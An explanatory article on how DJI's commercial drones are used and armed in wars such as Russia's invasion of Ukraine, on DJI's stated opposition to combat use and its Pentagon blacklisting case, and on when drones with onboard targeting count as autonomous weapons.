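# DJI, armed commercial drones and the debate over autonomous weapons

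## DJI and the use of commercial drones in war

DJI, short for Da-Jiang Innovations, is a Chinese technology company based in Shenzhen and the world's largest maker of consumer drones. Frank Wang founded it in 2006. It sells small camera drones to hobbyists and film crews, larger aircraft for surveying, inspection and crop spraying, and handheld cameras. Its revenue in 2025 was about 80 billion yuan (US$11.5 billion). Its aircraft are commercial drones, which are small uncrewed aircraft sold on the open market. Since the mid-2010s, armies and armed groups have also used such drones in war, at first mostly for observation and later for attacks. Weaponization means fitting a drone with a munition or otherwise adapting it to attack. This practice has drawn DJI into the debate over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention.

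Estimates of DJI's market share depend on what the estimator counts. CKGSB, a Chinese business school, cites industry estimates of over 70 percent of the global consumer market, while other estimates run above 90 percent. *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States*, from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gives 70 percent of the whole drone market in 2024. The trade news site DroneXL (2026), citing Federal Aviation Administration research, reported that DJI aircraft made up 96 percent of detected drone operations in the United States, against 1 percent for the American maker Skydio. The American figure measures flights instead of sales, and most of those flights involve small consumer models, which Skydio does not make. On any of these measures, a soldier who needs a small drone quickly will most likely get a DJI.

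### What a camera drone offers a soldier

Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) examines attacks on the Ukrainian city of Kherson with small four-rotor drones, or quadcopters. These drones typically cost between a few hundred and two thousand dollars, so a unit can afford to lose one. The DJI models that appear most often in the study are from the Mavic 3 series. They weigh a little over 900 grams and measure about 38 centimetres diagonally.

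Most of the features that film-makers pay for in these drones also have a military use. The camera hangs from a gimbal, a motorized mount that stays level when the drone tilts. This keeps the picture steady even at high zoom, so a pilot can make out a person from a height at which that person may not notice the drone. Some models also have a thermal camera for flying at night. A radio link carries live video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Human Rights Watch puts the link's range at 5 to 25 kilometres for the quadcopters it studied, which allows the pilot to stay well out of the target's sight.

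When the pilot lets go of the sticks, a DJI drone's flight software uses satellite positioning and onboard sensors to keep the drone in place. A beginner can learn to fly one quickly, and because the drone can hover by itself over a chosen spot, it can also drop things fairly accurately.

The drones have small batteries and light motors, so a heavy load, wind or extreme temperatures shorten their flights. Residents of Kherson told the researchers that attacks were less frequent on rainy days. Some had seen drones sitting on rooftops, which saves battery, until a pilot sent them after someone.

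### Scouting, dropping munitions and flying into the target

Scouting is the oldest military use of commercial drones and the least visible in casualty reports. Artillery crews usually cannot see their targets. A drone overhead supplies the target's position and then shows where each shell lands, so the crew can correct its aim. In interviews in 2022, a Ukrainian teenager, Andrii Pokrasa, and his father described using a small consumer drone to find a Russian column on the road from Zhytomyr to Kyiv in the opening weeks of the Russian invasion. They passed its coordinates to the Ukrainian army, whose artillery then struck it. Soldiers on both sides soon flew such missions routinely. *They are hunting us*, a May 2025 paper by the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, notes that both armies are widely reported to use DJI drones for reconnaissance and surveillance.

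To drop munitions, a commercial drone needs an added release mechanism and a small explosive, often a grenade. Human Rights Watch documented an attack on Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old mother of two who was cycling towards Kherson on 28 September 2024. A drone took off from a roof, followed her for nearly 300 metres and dropped a munition that exploded a couple of metres to her left, wounding her in the neck, leg and rib. The researchers verified two videos of the attack, both from Russian military-affiliated Telegram channels. The caption on one described her as a Ukrainian soldier. Because the drone can fly home after an attack and be rearmed, it makes sense to use an expensive camera drone this way.

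A drone that flies into its target destroys itself along with its load. On 31 October 2024, a man identified in the study only as Vitaliy was driving through Antonivka, a suburb of Kherson, to the hospital where his mother was receiving chemotherapy. Verified footage shows a quadcopter travelling about 1.2 kilometres along the main road before hitting the rear of his car. The explosion tore off a wheel and left him with a concussion. He continued to the hospital on foot.

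### FPV strike drones are mostly not DJI aircraft

News coverage often fails to distinguish the two kinds of attack drone, but the difference matters for judging what DJI could prevent. Armies now carry out most one-way attacks with FPV ("first-person view") drones. The pilot steers by live video from the drone's camera, usually wearing video goggles. The design comes from hobby racing. Workshops and factories assemble the drones from motors, radios, cameras and flight electronics that many companies sell, then add an explosive charge. An FPV drone is fast and agile but generally lacks the Mavic's steady hover and high-quality camera, and takes far more practice to fly.

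DJI also makes parts that are used in strike drones. Its digital video system for hobbyists consists of a small camera and transmitter that mount on the drone, and matching goggles. Some builders use it on strike drones because the picture is much sharper than that of older analogue systems. Analogue video costs less, though, so builders usually choose it for drones that will fly only once.

The VT-40 is one of the Russian drones that have emerged alongside DJI models. It is made by Sudoplatov, a Russian group that describes itself as a volunteer organization and builds drones for the Russian military. According to Human Rights Watch, Sudoplatov says on its Telegram channel that the VT-40 has a range of 7 to 10 kilometres and a payload of roughly 1.3 to 3 kilograms, which can be more than the weight of an entire DJI Mavic 3.

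Ukraine's defence ministry set a target of buying about 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, each costing a few hundred dollars. Nobody outside the Russian and Ukrainian armies has a comparable figure for DJI aircraft. Between 17 August and 2 December 2024, one Russian Telegram channel posted photographs of 103 DJI drones still in their original packaging, which it described as donations to units in the Kherson region.

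### The spread since 2016

Islamic State was the first group to be widely noticed for using commercial drones as weapons. In October 2016, one of its small drones exploded in northern Iraq after Kurdish fighters picked it up to examine it, killing two of them. Within months, the group's pilots were dropping grenade-sized munitions from quadcopters in the battle for Mosul. On 4 August 2018, two drones carrying explosives blew up near a military parade in Caracas where Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was speaking. He was unhurt. Venezuelan officials identified the drones as DJI Matrice 600s, six-rotor aircraft made to carry professional cameras.

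Commercial drones had been used occasionally in earlier wars, but from February 2022 both sides in Ukraine used them routinely, with volunteers buying drones for the front. Hamas used small quadcopters to drop explosives on Israeli posts along the Gaza border in its attack of 7 October 2023, and the Israeli military has used DJI drones in the war that followed. In Sudan, the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have both flown commercial drones since their war began in April 2023. The basic method has changed little since Mosul, but the war in Ukraine has involved many more drones and produced a large body of footage for investigators to work from.

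### The evidence from Kherson

Russian troops took Kherson, on the northern bank of the Dnipro River, in March 2022 and lost it that November. They have since held positions a few kilometres away across the river, within easy range of a small quadcopter. Human Rights Watch investigated drone attacks in two riverside areas, Antonivka and the Dniprovskyi district. Its researchers interviewed 59 people, 36 of whom had survived or witnessed drone attacks. They also analysed 83 videos from Russian military-affiliated Telegram channels and 60 videos and photographs from witnesses, and checked locations against satellite and street-level images.

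Human Rights Watch (2025) documented at least 45 strikes between June and December 2024 that appeared to target civilians or civilian objects deliberately. In eight cases, the researchers matched a witness's account to the attackers' own footage. In one, an ambulance crew had come at night for two people wounded by an earlier drone, and a thermal video shows a munition falling towards the group. It killed the doctor, Serhiy Kuchirenko, and wounded his assistant. Other drones scattered antipersonnel mines, or dropped bottles of flammable liquid on shops and vehicles.

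City officials counted at least 30 civilians killed and 483 injured by drones in Kherson between 1 May and 16 December 2024. Antonivka's population fell from 4,570 to 2,300 over roughly the same months. Human Rights Watch concluded that the attacks included war crimes and apparent crimes against humanity, and that their main purpose was to spread terror.

The researchers identified the manufacturers by comparing the on-screen display in the attack videos (the small map, the typeface, the wording of messages) with manuals and other material that the makers had published. They confirmed DJI drones in 27 attacks, drones from Autel, another Chinese company, in two, and Sudoplatov's VT-40 in one. DJI, which suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, acknowledged that its drones have been used in combat there. The tally is strong evidence that DJI drones carried out a large share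 of these attacks. It is weaker evidence about the makeup of the Russian drone fleet, because it rests on clips that Russian channels chose to post and because the researchers did not study strikes on distinct military targets.

The researchers were also cautious about classing victims as civilians. Ukrainian forces also drive civilian vehicles, and in most of another 42 videos of strikes on cars, the researchers could not establish who was using the vehicle. They left two further cases out of their count of attacks on civilians because the men in them might have been soldiers, including one who had pulled an assault rifle from his car.

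UN investigators reached similar conclusions from separate evidence. For the May 2025 paper, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine interviewed 91 people and geolocated 124 videos. It found that DJI models appeared most often in posts about the drones Russian units were flying in the region, and concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity. Russian officials have made similar accusations against Ukraine. Neither Human Rights Watch nor the Commission could verify those claims, in the Commission's case because it lacked access and Russia did not cooperate.

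By October 2025, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) was describing attacks over a wider area, along more than 300 kilometres of the river in three regions, where local authorities had counted over 200 civilians killed and over 2,000 injured since July 2024. In May, the Commission had written that Russian forces mostly used modified civilian drones and only occasionally ones that explode on impact. In October it still cited the Mavic 3 frequently, but drones that explode on impact had become more common in reports during 2025, notably the VT-40 and the fixed-wing Molniya, both Russian-made. Russian forces had learned this kind of attack with DJI aircraft but were coming to depend on them less.

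Drone attacks have also multiplied. In August 2024 the regional governor counted about 3,300 in thirty days, or some 770 a week. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine’s Kherson Oblast*, reported the governor's figure for this autumn as up to 6,500 strikes a week. The first figure is an average and the second a peak, and both come from a party to the war, but an eightfold difference is hard to explain by counting methods alone.

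Short-range drones of all makes killed 68 civilians and injured 380 across Ukraine in October 2026, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). They caused 19 percent of the month's civilian casualties, compared with 55 percent for long-range missiles and drones. Casualties in the Kherson region were lower than in previous months, which the Mission linked in part to a temporary local ceasefire around Oleshky. Russia had resumed its attacks on the region by 2 November, according to Ukrainian authorities cited in Euronews' *Russia resumes attacks on Ukraine's Kherson region after truce ends, Kyiv says* (2026).

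Both investigations attribute the choice of target to human pilots. In the footage that the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reviewed, a remote pilot could watch through the drone's camera in real time, pick a target and release the explosive. In some of the attacks on cars, the pilot waited until the vehicle had stopped and the passengers were opening the doors. The investigators could infer intent because a pilot with so clear a view knew that the person below was a civilian. The attacks depended on a cheap aircraft, a good live picture and a pilot willing to use them in this way, not on onboard targeting software.

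## DJI's opposition to weaponizing its drones

DJI's public position is that its drones are civilian products and that nobody should use them to fight. It set this out in two statements in 2022. The first came in April, eight weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the second in November, a month after the US Department of Defense put DJI on a list of "Chinese military companies".

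DJI says it does not design or sell drones for combat, opposes attaching weapons to them, and refuses to help anyone modify them for fighting. It also says that its resellers promise to turn away customers who clearly plan to use the drones in combat, and that it cannot control a drone after the sale. The claim about control appears in the November statement by DJI (2022) but not in the April one, also by DJI (2022), and other wording changed between the two.

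| Subject | 21 April 2022 | 3 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and sales | None "for military use" | None "for combat operations" |
| Repairs and service | None for drones identified as used for "military purposes" | None for drones identified as used for "combat purposes" |
| Modifications | Refuses any that enable "military use" | Refuses any that enable "active combat use" |
| Resellers | "Have committed" to the policy | "Certify" that they will follow it |
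| Use after sale | Not mentioned | DJI cannot influence it |

Only the April wording covers military uses other than combat, such as an army mapping a training ground or inspecting a bridge with a DJI drone. DJI gave no reason for the change in November and has kept the narrower wording since. The terms of sale it cited to Human Rights Watch in 2025 forbid direct or indirect "combat use", which would plausibly include spotting for artillery. In August 2026 the company again condemned the use of its products in combat, according to Xinhua's *DJI welcomes U.S. court order to review its "military company" designation* (2026).

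In November 2022, DJI described itself as the only drone company to clearly denounce combat use. But its competitor Autel had published a statement on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's invasion of Ukraine began, denouncing any use of its drones to harm people or property.

### Design, modifications and resellers

DJI's claim about how it designs and markets its drones holds up fairly well. The Pentagon, which had good reason to look for contrary evidence, found that certain militaries have used DJI drones. But it did not find that DJI had designed or marketed them for that purpose, as Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025). Armies bought the drones anyway, and the US Army flew them until August 2017, when it told its units to stop because of cybersecurity concerns.

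There is also no public evidence that DJI has helped anyone arm a drone. In Kherson, Russian forces or their suppliers made the modifications. DJI's claim in November 2022 that it takes "active steps" against such modifications is harder to believe. When Human Rights Watch asked whether the company could, for example, disable a drone after detecting altered software, DJI replied that its products have no functions for monitoring their use or disabling them remotely. Its terms of use forbid customers to modify the drone or its apps, but they are unlikely to deter soldiers from attaching grenades.

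The reseller pledge is easy to meet. DJI sells mainly through other companies, including online platforms such as Amazon and Alibaba, and its partners promise to refuse customers who "clearly plan" to use the drones in combat. That covers a buyer who orders in the name of an army unit, but not a volunteer who buys two drones without comment and drives them to the front. DJI described no audits in either statement.

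Autel's stated rules are stricter than DJI's. Autel says it requires all customers to sign a commitment that the end users are not military organizations, and that it blacklists distributors who divert drones to sensitive regions. Human Rights Watch still found Autel drones in Kherson, though in far fewer attacks than DJI's. DJI sells far more drones, so this difference doesn't prove that Autel's checks work better.

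### The 2022 sales halt

On 26 April 2022, DJI announced that it would temporarily suspend all business in Russia and Ukraine while it reassessed "compliance requirements in various jurisdictions" (DJI, 2022). Kirton (2022) reported in *Chinese company DJI Technology Co suspends sales in Ukraine & Russia* that DJI was the first major Chinese company to halt sales to Russia.

DJI said its suspension of sales in Russia and Ukraine was a statement about "our principles" and not about any country, as quoted in Gordon's *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia* (2022). A spokesperson quoted in Caixin's *Drone-Maker DJI Temporarily Stops Doing Business in Russia and Ukraine* (2022) would not give a specific reason for the suspension, but said the review was meant to ensure that DJI followed the laws of governments around the world, including China's Export Control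 Law.

The temporary halt was still in force three years later. In April 2025 DJI told Human Rights Watch that it had ended sales and services in Russia and Ukraine and had removed the flight app for its consumer drones from the App Store there. Traders in China and third countries still shipped DJI drones to Russia, and Ukrainian volunteers bought them in shops elsewhere in Europe. The Russian Telegram photographs from Kherson showing boxed DJI drones appeared more than two years after the halt began.

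Some pro-Russian channels also posted receipts that seemed to come from authorized DJI resellers in Russia, and shops in Moscow advertise themselves as authorized. DJI responded that these sellers' claims are false. If so, they never signed the reseller pledge and have not broken it, and DJI has no contract with them to terminate.

### What DJI can do after a sale

DJI's claim that it cannot influence how people use a drone after the sale is reasonable for a single aircraft but not for a whole region. For years its flight software included geofencing, which stops a drone from flying in listed areas. In early 2017, when Islamic State was using drones to drop munitions over Mosul, DJI added large parts of Iraq and Syria to the list without announcing it.

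Such a no-fly zone also grounds the camera drones of journalists and aid workers. Determined users can get around it, as people have repeatedly done with DJI's software limits in war and in peacetime. Nobody has published evidence of how many attacks the 2017 zones prevented, but by creating them DJI showed that it was able and willing to restrict its drones in a war zone after selling them.

In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, called on DJI to ground the drones that Russia's military was using. DJI replied that it could not switch off individual aircraft. It offered to geofence all of Ukraine if the government formally requested this, but warned that the zone would affect every DJI drone there. Ukraine's own forces depended on DJI drones for scouting, so the offer was of little use to them.

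Fedorov also complained about AeroScope, a receiver that DJI sold to police forces and airports for spotting intruding drones. Every DJI drone at the time broadcast an identification signal, which AeroScope used to locate both the drone and its pilot. This helps police find someone who is flying dangerously near an airport, but on a battlefield an enemy can use it to target the pilot. Ukrainian officials said that Russian forces were using AeroScope to do this while Ukraine's own units malfunctioned, and they suspected DJI of favouring Russia, which DJI denied. The company knew of faults in Ukraine but suggested that power and internet failures had caused them, and said that it could not turn the signal off.

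No public evidence has shown that DJI sabotaged Ukraine's AeroScope receivers. But the company had maintained that the drone signals they pick up were encrypted, and in late April 2022 it conceded that they were not, so other people's equipment could read them too. DJI later discontinued AeroScope.

Three years later, DJI told Human Rights Watch that it does not track its users, that collecting such information would be impractical, and that monitoring them would violate their privacy. DJI's sale of AeroScope is consistent with this, because AeroScope picked up radio signals locally and did not require DJI to monitor anyone. But privacy is not a reason to reject geofencing, since a drone can check its position against a stored map without reporting it to anyone. DJI does not block its drones from operating in Russia and Ukraine, though Autel says it blocks its own there.

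In January 2025, DJI stopped using geofencing to enforce its no-fly zones in the United States, after similar changes in much of Europe the year before. Its app now shows warnings that the pilot can dismiss, including around airports and prisons. DJI argued that regulators should decide where people may fly and that pilots should be responsible for their choices. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, publicly criticized the decision. In a court brief filed after the U.S. change, DJI's lawyers still listed geofencing among its drones' safety features.

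The 2025 change concerned civil airspace and has little direct bearing on war. But DJI considers no-fly zones the responsibility of governments, so it will probably not choose to impose one around a battlefield.

### Sudan, Gaza and consistency

In a study of foreign weapons and equipment in Sudan's civil war, Human Rights Watch (2024) identified DJI aircraft in five online posts and concluded that both the army and the Rapid Support Forces appeared to use them, including for attacks. In a reply accompanying the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Sudan* (2025), DJI wrote that it has no authorized resellers in Sudan, is "in no way contributing to the conflict" and makes products that are "not weapons or arms by any standard definition". Without resellers there, DJI has no sales in Sudan to halt. Its description of its products is correct for drones as sold, but Human Rights Watch was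 describing drones that someone had armed.

Israel is a harder case because DJI sells drones there. In May 2025, Al Jazeera's verification unit, Sanad, reported that the Israeli military had adapted DJI drones for use in Gaza. According to a summary by DroneXL (2025), the findings included an attack on 17 July 2024 in which an Agras, a large crop-spraying drone, bombed a Turkish charity's building in Jabalia, about 100 metres from a school sheltering displaced people. Soldiers also used Mavics for reconnaissance and the small Avata to explore tunnels. Footage from December 2023 showed an Avata following a detainee whom soldiers had forced to check a school.

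DJI told Sanad that it would never accept the use of its products to cause harm. It did not halt sales to Israel or impose a no-fly zone over Gaza, and it did not answer when Sanad asked whether it would take measures like those it took in 2022. DJI was probably not the main source of Israel's armed quadcopters. Soldiers told +972 Magazine that the type they used most often was made by Autel, and that troops on the ground flew the drones manually.

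If DJI halted sales to Russia and Ukraine in 2022 on principle, it should have halted sales to Israel as well. It cannot easily reply that Israel was defending itself, because it cut off Ukraine too and insisted that it was not judging either country. The explanation DJI gave Caixin removes the contradiction, since a company worried about sanctions and export law had strong reasons to leave Russia and much weaker ones to leave Israel. On that reading, though, the halt is poor evidence that DJI generally opposes combat use.

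More suspensions would also cut off farmers and rescue teams, and the Russian experience suggests that armies would find other suppliers. But these would also be reasons to end the existing suspension, which DJI has kept. To be consistent, DJI would need to publish what triggers a suspension, such as credible evidence that an army is using its drones in attacks, and respond the same way wherever that happens.

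DJI has options short of a boycott. Human Rights Watch recommended that drone companies give the public a way to report attacks and pass the allegations on to retailers, who would have to raise them with their customers. It also asked companies to help courts interpret flight logs. DJI could do all of this in any war without choosing a side or waiting for governments to require geofencing or customer checks.

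### The robot makers' pledge

On 6 October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers published an open letter against weaponizing general-purpose robots, chiefly four-legged machines that can climb stairs and cross rough ground. The other signatories were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. They promised not to weaponize their robots or help others do so, to review customers' plans "when possible", and to explore technical features that would reduce the risk of weaponization.

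DJI's policy is broader in one respect, because its terms rule out combat use whether or not the drone is armed. The robot makers objected only to weapons and expressly accepted the technologies that governments already use for defence and policing, so a signatory can sell an army an unarmed robot for scouting. But the robot makers promised more on enforcement. They undertook to look at customers themselves, which DJI leaves largely to resellers, and to work on technical safeguards, which DJI has been relaxing. This is easier for Boston Dynamics, whose robots cost tens of thousands of dollars and go to a limited number of mostly corporate buyers, than for DJI, whose products anyone can order online.

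Neither policy provides for outside inspection or penalties. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed soldiers on exercise in Cambodia with a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked like a Unitree model. Unitree denied selling to the Chinese military, and DJI gives a similar answer about its drones.

### The "Chinese military company" case

DJI's policy against weaponizing its drones has come before a court in the company's dispute with the Pentagon. A US law known as Section 1260H requires the Secretary of Defense to publish an annual list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. A company can qualify because the Chinese military owns or controls it, or because it is a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. DJI has been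 on the list since October 2022. The listing, which is separate from the Federal Communications Commission's restrictions, bars the Defense Department from contracting with DJI. A wider ban on buying its products through third parties starts in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (2026).

DJI sued the Pentagon in October 2024. Judge Friedman ruled for the Pentagon in September 2025 but rejected several of its arguments. He found that a state-owned company's purchase of an unknown number of DJI shares in 2018 did not amount to control. He also rejected the Pentagon's attempt to tie DJI to a development zone in Xi'an, which relied partly on the location of DJI's headquarters, more than 1,000 miles away in Shenzhen.

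The surviving ground for listing DJI was its status as a National Enterprise Technology Center, which brings subsidies and tax breaks. A Chinese planning agency with military connections had granted it in December 2020. DJI objected that makers of dishwashers and sausages have the same status. Friedman answered that such companies would not be listed, because the law also requires a contribution to China's defence industrial base.

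Friedman applied a test to that requirement from his earlier ruling on Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. Under that test, a company contributes if its product has "substantial military application or benefit", even if the company supplies no army. He wrote that "whether or not DJI's policies prohibit military use is irrelevant", and considered the test met because Russian and Ukrainian forces had fitted DJI drones with explosives.

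A government worried about what a rival's industry could supply in wartime has good reason to judge by capability rather than intentions, because a private company may change its intentions or the state may force it to. DJI objected that such a test has no limit. Friedman's word "substantial" sets some limit, but pickup trucks and mobile phones would arguably meet the test too. The battlefield evidence he cited came from Russia and Ukraine, so it proves that the drones are useful to armies but does not establish what DJI does for China's army.

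On 14 August 2026 a federal appeals court reversed this part of the ruling. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Circuit Judge Garcia (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon had blacked out its whole explanation of how DJI contributes to the defence industry, except for the heading. Friedman had relied instead on the government's courtroom arguments and other parts of its report. Courts may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave, so the case went back to the district court, which may now read the classified text. The Hesai ruling was overturned in the same month on a different ground, the right of listed companies to due process, according to *James Tysse Named Litigator of the Week by The American Lawyer* (2026), an announcement by Akin, Hesai's law firm.

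Garcia did not mention DJI's no-combat policy or decide whether capability is the right test. Friedman's dismissal of the policy no longer supports a judgment against DJI, but no higher court has disagreed with it.

The appeals court rejected DJI's other arguments, and the company remains on the list. The Pentagon had already listed it again in June 2026 for new reasons, including an alleged affiliation with the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, and an industrial award called "Single Champion". Garcia said it was unclear whether the new reasons had factual support and would be enough on their own to justify the listing. Because the new reasons concern DJI's ties to the Chinese state, a promise about how customers may use its drones would not address them. No further ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

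## When a cheap drone counts as an autonomous weapon

In the attacks on Kherson, pilots watched their victims on a screen and chose when to strike. On some drones, software now does part of that job, and whether such a drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on which part the software does.

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Diplomats use much the same wording at the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the main forum for talks on the subject. A drone can meet this definition even if a person decides to launch it, because a person launches every such weapon.

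| Drone | Who or what picks the target | Who or what carries out the attack | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-flown DJI drone with a grenade | Pilot | Pilot | No |
| Camera drone following a person by subject tracking | User | No attack | No |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Pilot | Software, over the last stretch | Usually not, but disputed |
| Self-targeting drone with no radio link | Software, after launch | Software | Yes |

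A hand-flown DJI drone is clearly not an autonomous weapon. Its flight software holds it steady over a trench, but a pilot finds the trench and releases the grenade.

Subject tracking involves more automation but still falls outside the definition. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) tested the feature on two DJI models, the Mini 4 Pro and the Neo, and described how such systems typically work. The user marks a person on the screen. The software keeps that image as a reference, searches each new frame for the best match and draws a box around it. The drone turns or climbs to keep the box centred, and moves forwards or backwards to keep it the same size. Because the user chooses whom to follow, the drone would not be an autonomous weapon even if it carried a munition, as long as a pilot decided when to attack.

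People disagree most about FPV drones with terminal guidance. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a vehicle on the video feed and marks it, and software steers the drone the rest of the way. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, so these drones fall into the same category as heat-seeking missiles.

There are reasonable objections to excluding terminal guidance from the definition of an autonomous weapon. Once jamming cuts the radio link, the pilot cannot call off the attack if a family car pulls up beside the target. The software can also lose the marked vehicle and lock onto a similar one that nobody approved. And some systems find the target for the pilot. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic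 and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a Ukrainian module called ZIR that detects infantry, tanks, trucks and civilian cars, and locks on from a kilometre away. A pilot who approves a shape that the software has highlighted in a grainy picture has technically selected the target but exercised little judgment. Terminal guidance is clearly outside the definition only if the pilot has identified the particular vehicle and the drone attacks nothing else.

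The operator of a self-targeting drone gives it a direction and a type of object to attack. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says*, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, describes an operator sending a drone a certain way, showing it what a warehouse looks like, and telling it to attack the first one it comes to. The drone meets the definition of an autonomous weapon because nobody has picked that particular warehouse.

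### How onboard targeting works

CSIS divides automatic target recognition into three steps. The software first detects objects by scanning the camera picture for anything of possible interest. It then classifies each object, for example as a truck or a person, using patterns learned from example images. Finally, it tracks the object from frame to frame and predicts its movement. To attack, the drone also needs software that turns the object's position in the picture into flight commands. In terminal guidance, a human can detect and classify the target, leaving the drone to track it and steer. A self-targeting drone must also detect and classify the target itself, and these are the steps that decoys, camouflage, fog and darkness make hardest.

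Armies want terminal guidance mainly because of jamming. A jammer drowns a drone's radio link in noise. Troops put small jammers around valuable vehicles and positions, so pilots often lose control in the last few hundred metres, when steering matters most. A drone with terminal guidance can lock on to its target from outside the jammer's range and steer itself the rest of the way. The guidance also helps when a hill blocks the signal or when video delay makes a moving vehicle hard to hit. According to Trench Art, a newsletter on military affairs, FPV drones began to get AI guidance on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

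A self-targeting drone can operate without any radio link. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) explains that such a drone has no control signal to jam and emits nothing for a radio detector to pick up, so defenders have to shoot it down. Drones can also resist jamming without targeting themselves. Both armies fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which jammers cannot affect and which keeps the pilot in charge, though the fibre limits range and can snag.

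### Hit rates with and without guidance

Bondar interviewed Ukrainian officers, officials and manufacturers for the 2025 study. She reported that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, and that units that had needed eight or nine drones per target often needed only one or two. These figures are consistent, since a 12 percent success rate means about eight drones per hit and a 75 percent rate means fewer than two. But they probably come from the same people, so they don't independently confirm each other.

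The comparison also somewhat overstates the software's benefit. Bondar's interviewees said highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without guidance, so the software roughly doubles their success rate. Success meant landing within a "reasonable" distance of the target, not hitting a tank's weak spot. The numbers appear to be estimates, some from companies that sell the guidance, rather than counts from a controlled trial.

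Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency, ran something closer to a trial in September 2026. Seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle after a two-kilometre flight. According to LB.ua (2026), a company needed two hits to pass, and six of the seven did. The result is encouraging for the makers but a loose measure of reliability, because a system that hits 80 percent of the time would pass about nine times in ten, and one that hits 60 percent of the time would still pass about two times in three.

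The drones in this trial had to find the vehicle from at least 500 metres away, after the pilot had let go of the controls. In the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, officials nonetheless said that a human still makes the decision to strike. On a test range with one vehicle, whoever sends the drone has also chosen the target. That would not be true on a road with traffic, where a drone that worked this way without a pilot's confirmation would be choosing its own target.

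### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city about 14 kilometres from the front. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model that Russia builds in large numbers, not a DJI aircraft.

The New York Times published the findings of Ukrainian investigators on 24 August. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), operators sent the drone towards the gas station. When it came close, its software picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and blew up near a group of people sheltering there.

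The investigators examined wreckage from this strike and from other Molniyas that had hit the city. According to Meduza (2026), a Russian independent news site, they found cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contacting an operator. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. The computer's contents were unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could read the stored terrain images and the code, which showed what kinds of object the drone was trained to attack.

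The code is much better evidence than the missing antennas or the Nvidia computer. If the officials described it correctly, it contained categories of targets, which a drone does not need for navigation. The missing antennas suggest that nobody was steering, but a drone can fly to fixed coordinates without a radio. DroneXL argues that a drone like that would have no use for an Nvidia computer, but such a computer can also help a drone navigate by matching its camera picture to stored terrain.

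The claim that the drone chose its own target comes from Ukrainian commanders, officials and experts, and Ukraine is a party to the war. Officials showed reporters the remains of two drones with Nvidia computers inside, but Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed three people does not appear in the Times article. The idea that this drone was aiming at propane tanks is an inference from what the software had been trained to recognize. It is unclear whether the drone had locked onto anything before it hit the wall.

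One could also argue that the operators chose the target when they chose the gas station, and that the software only decided where to hit it. Some cruise missiles have long used image matching in this way. Under the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition, the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target. On the Ukrainian account, the operators chose a place and a type of object, and the software chose the object. That meets the definition, though less clearly than a drone sent to look for any warehouse along its route would. Either way, the three people died because the software steered badly, not because it decided to kill them.

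### Earlier cases, including Libya

According to The Insider, another Russian independent outlet, Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths. Russia had probably used such weapons before. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published by CSIS in April 2026, describes intercepted V2U attack drones that had no equipment for operator control. It reports that V2Us selected targets independently and flew in groups, recognizing each other by painted markings. It also mentions "resulting civilian casualties", but casualties include the wounded, so this need not contradict Bondar's later claim about deaths. In the 2025 study, Bondar had written that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine.

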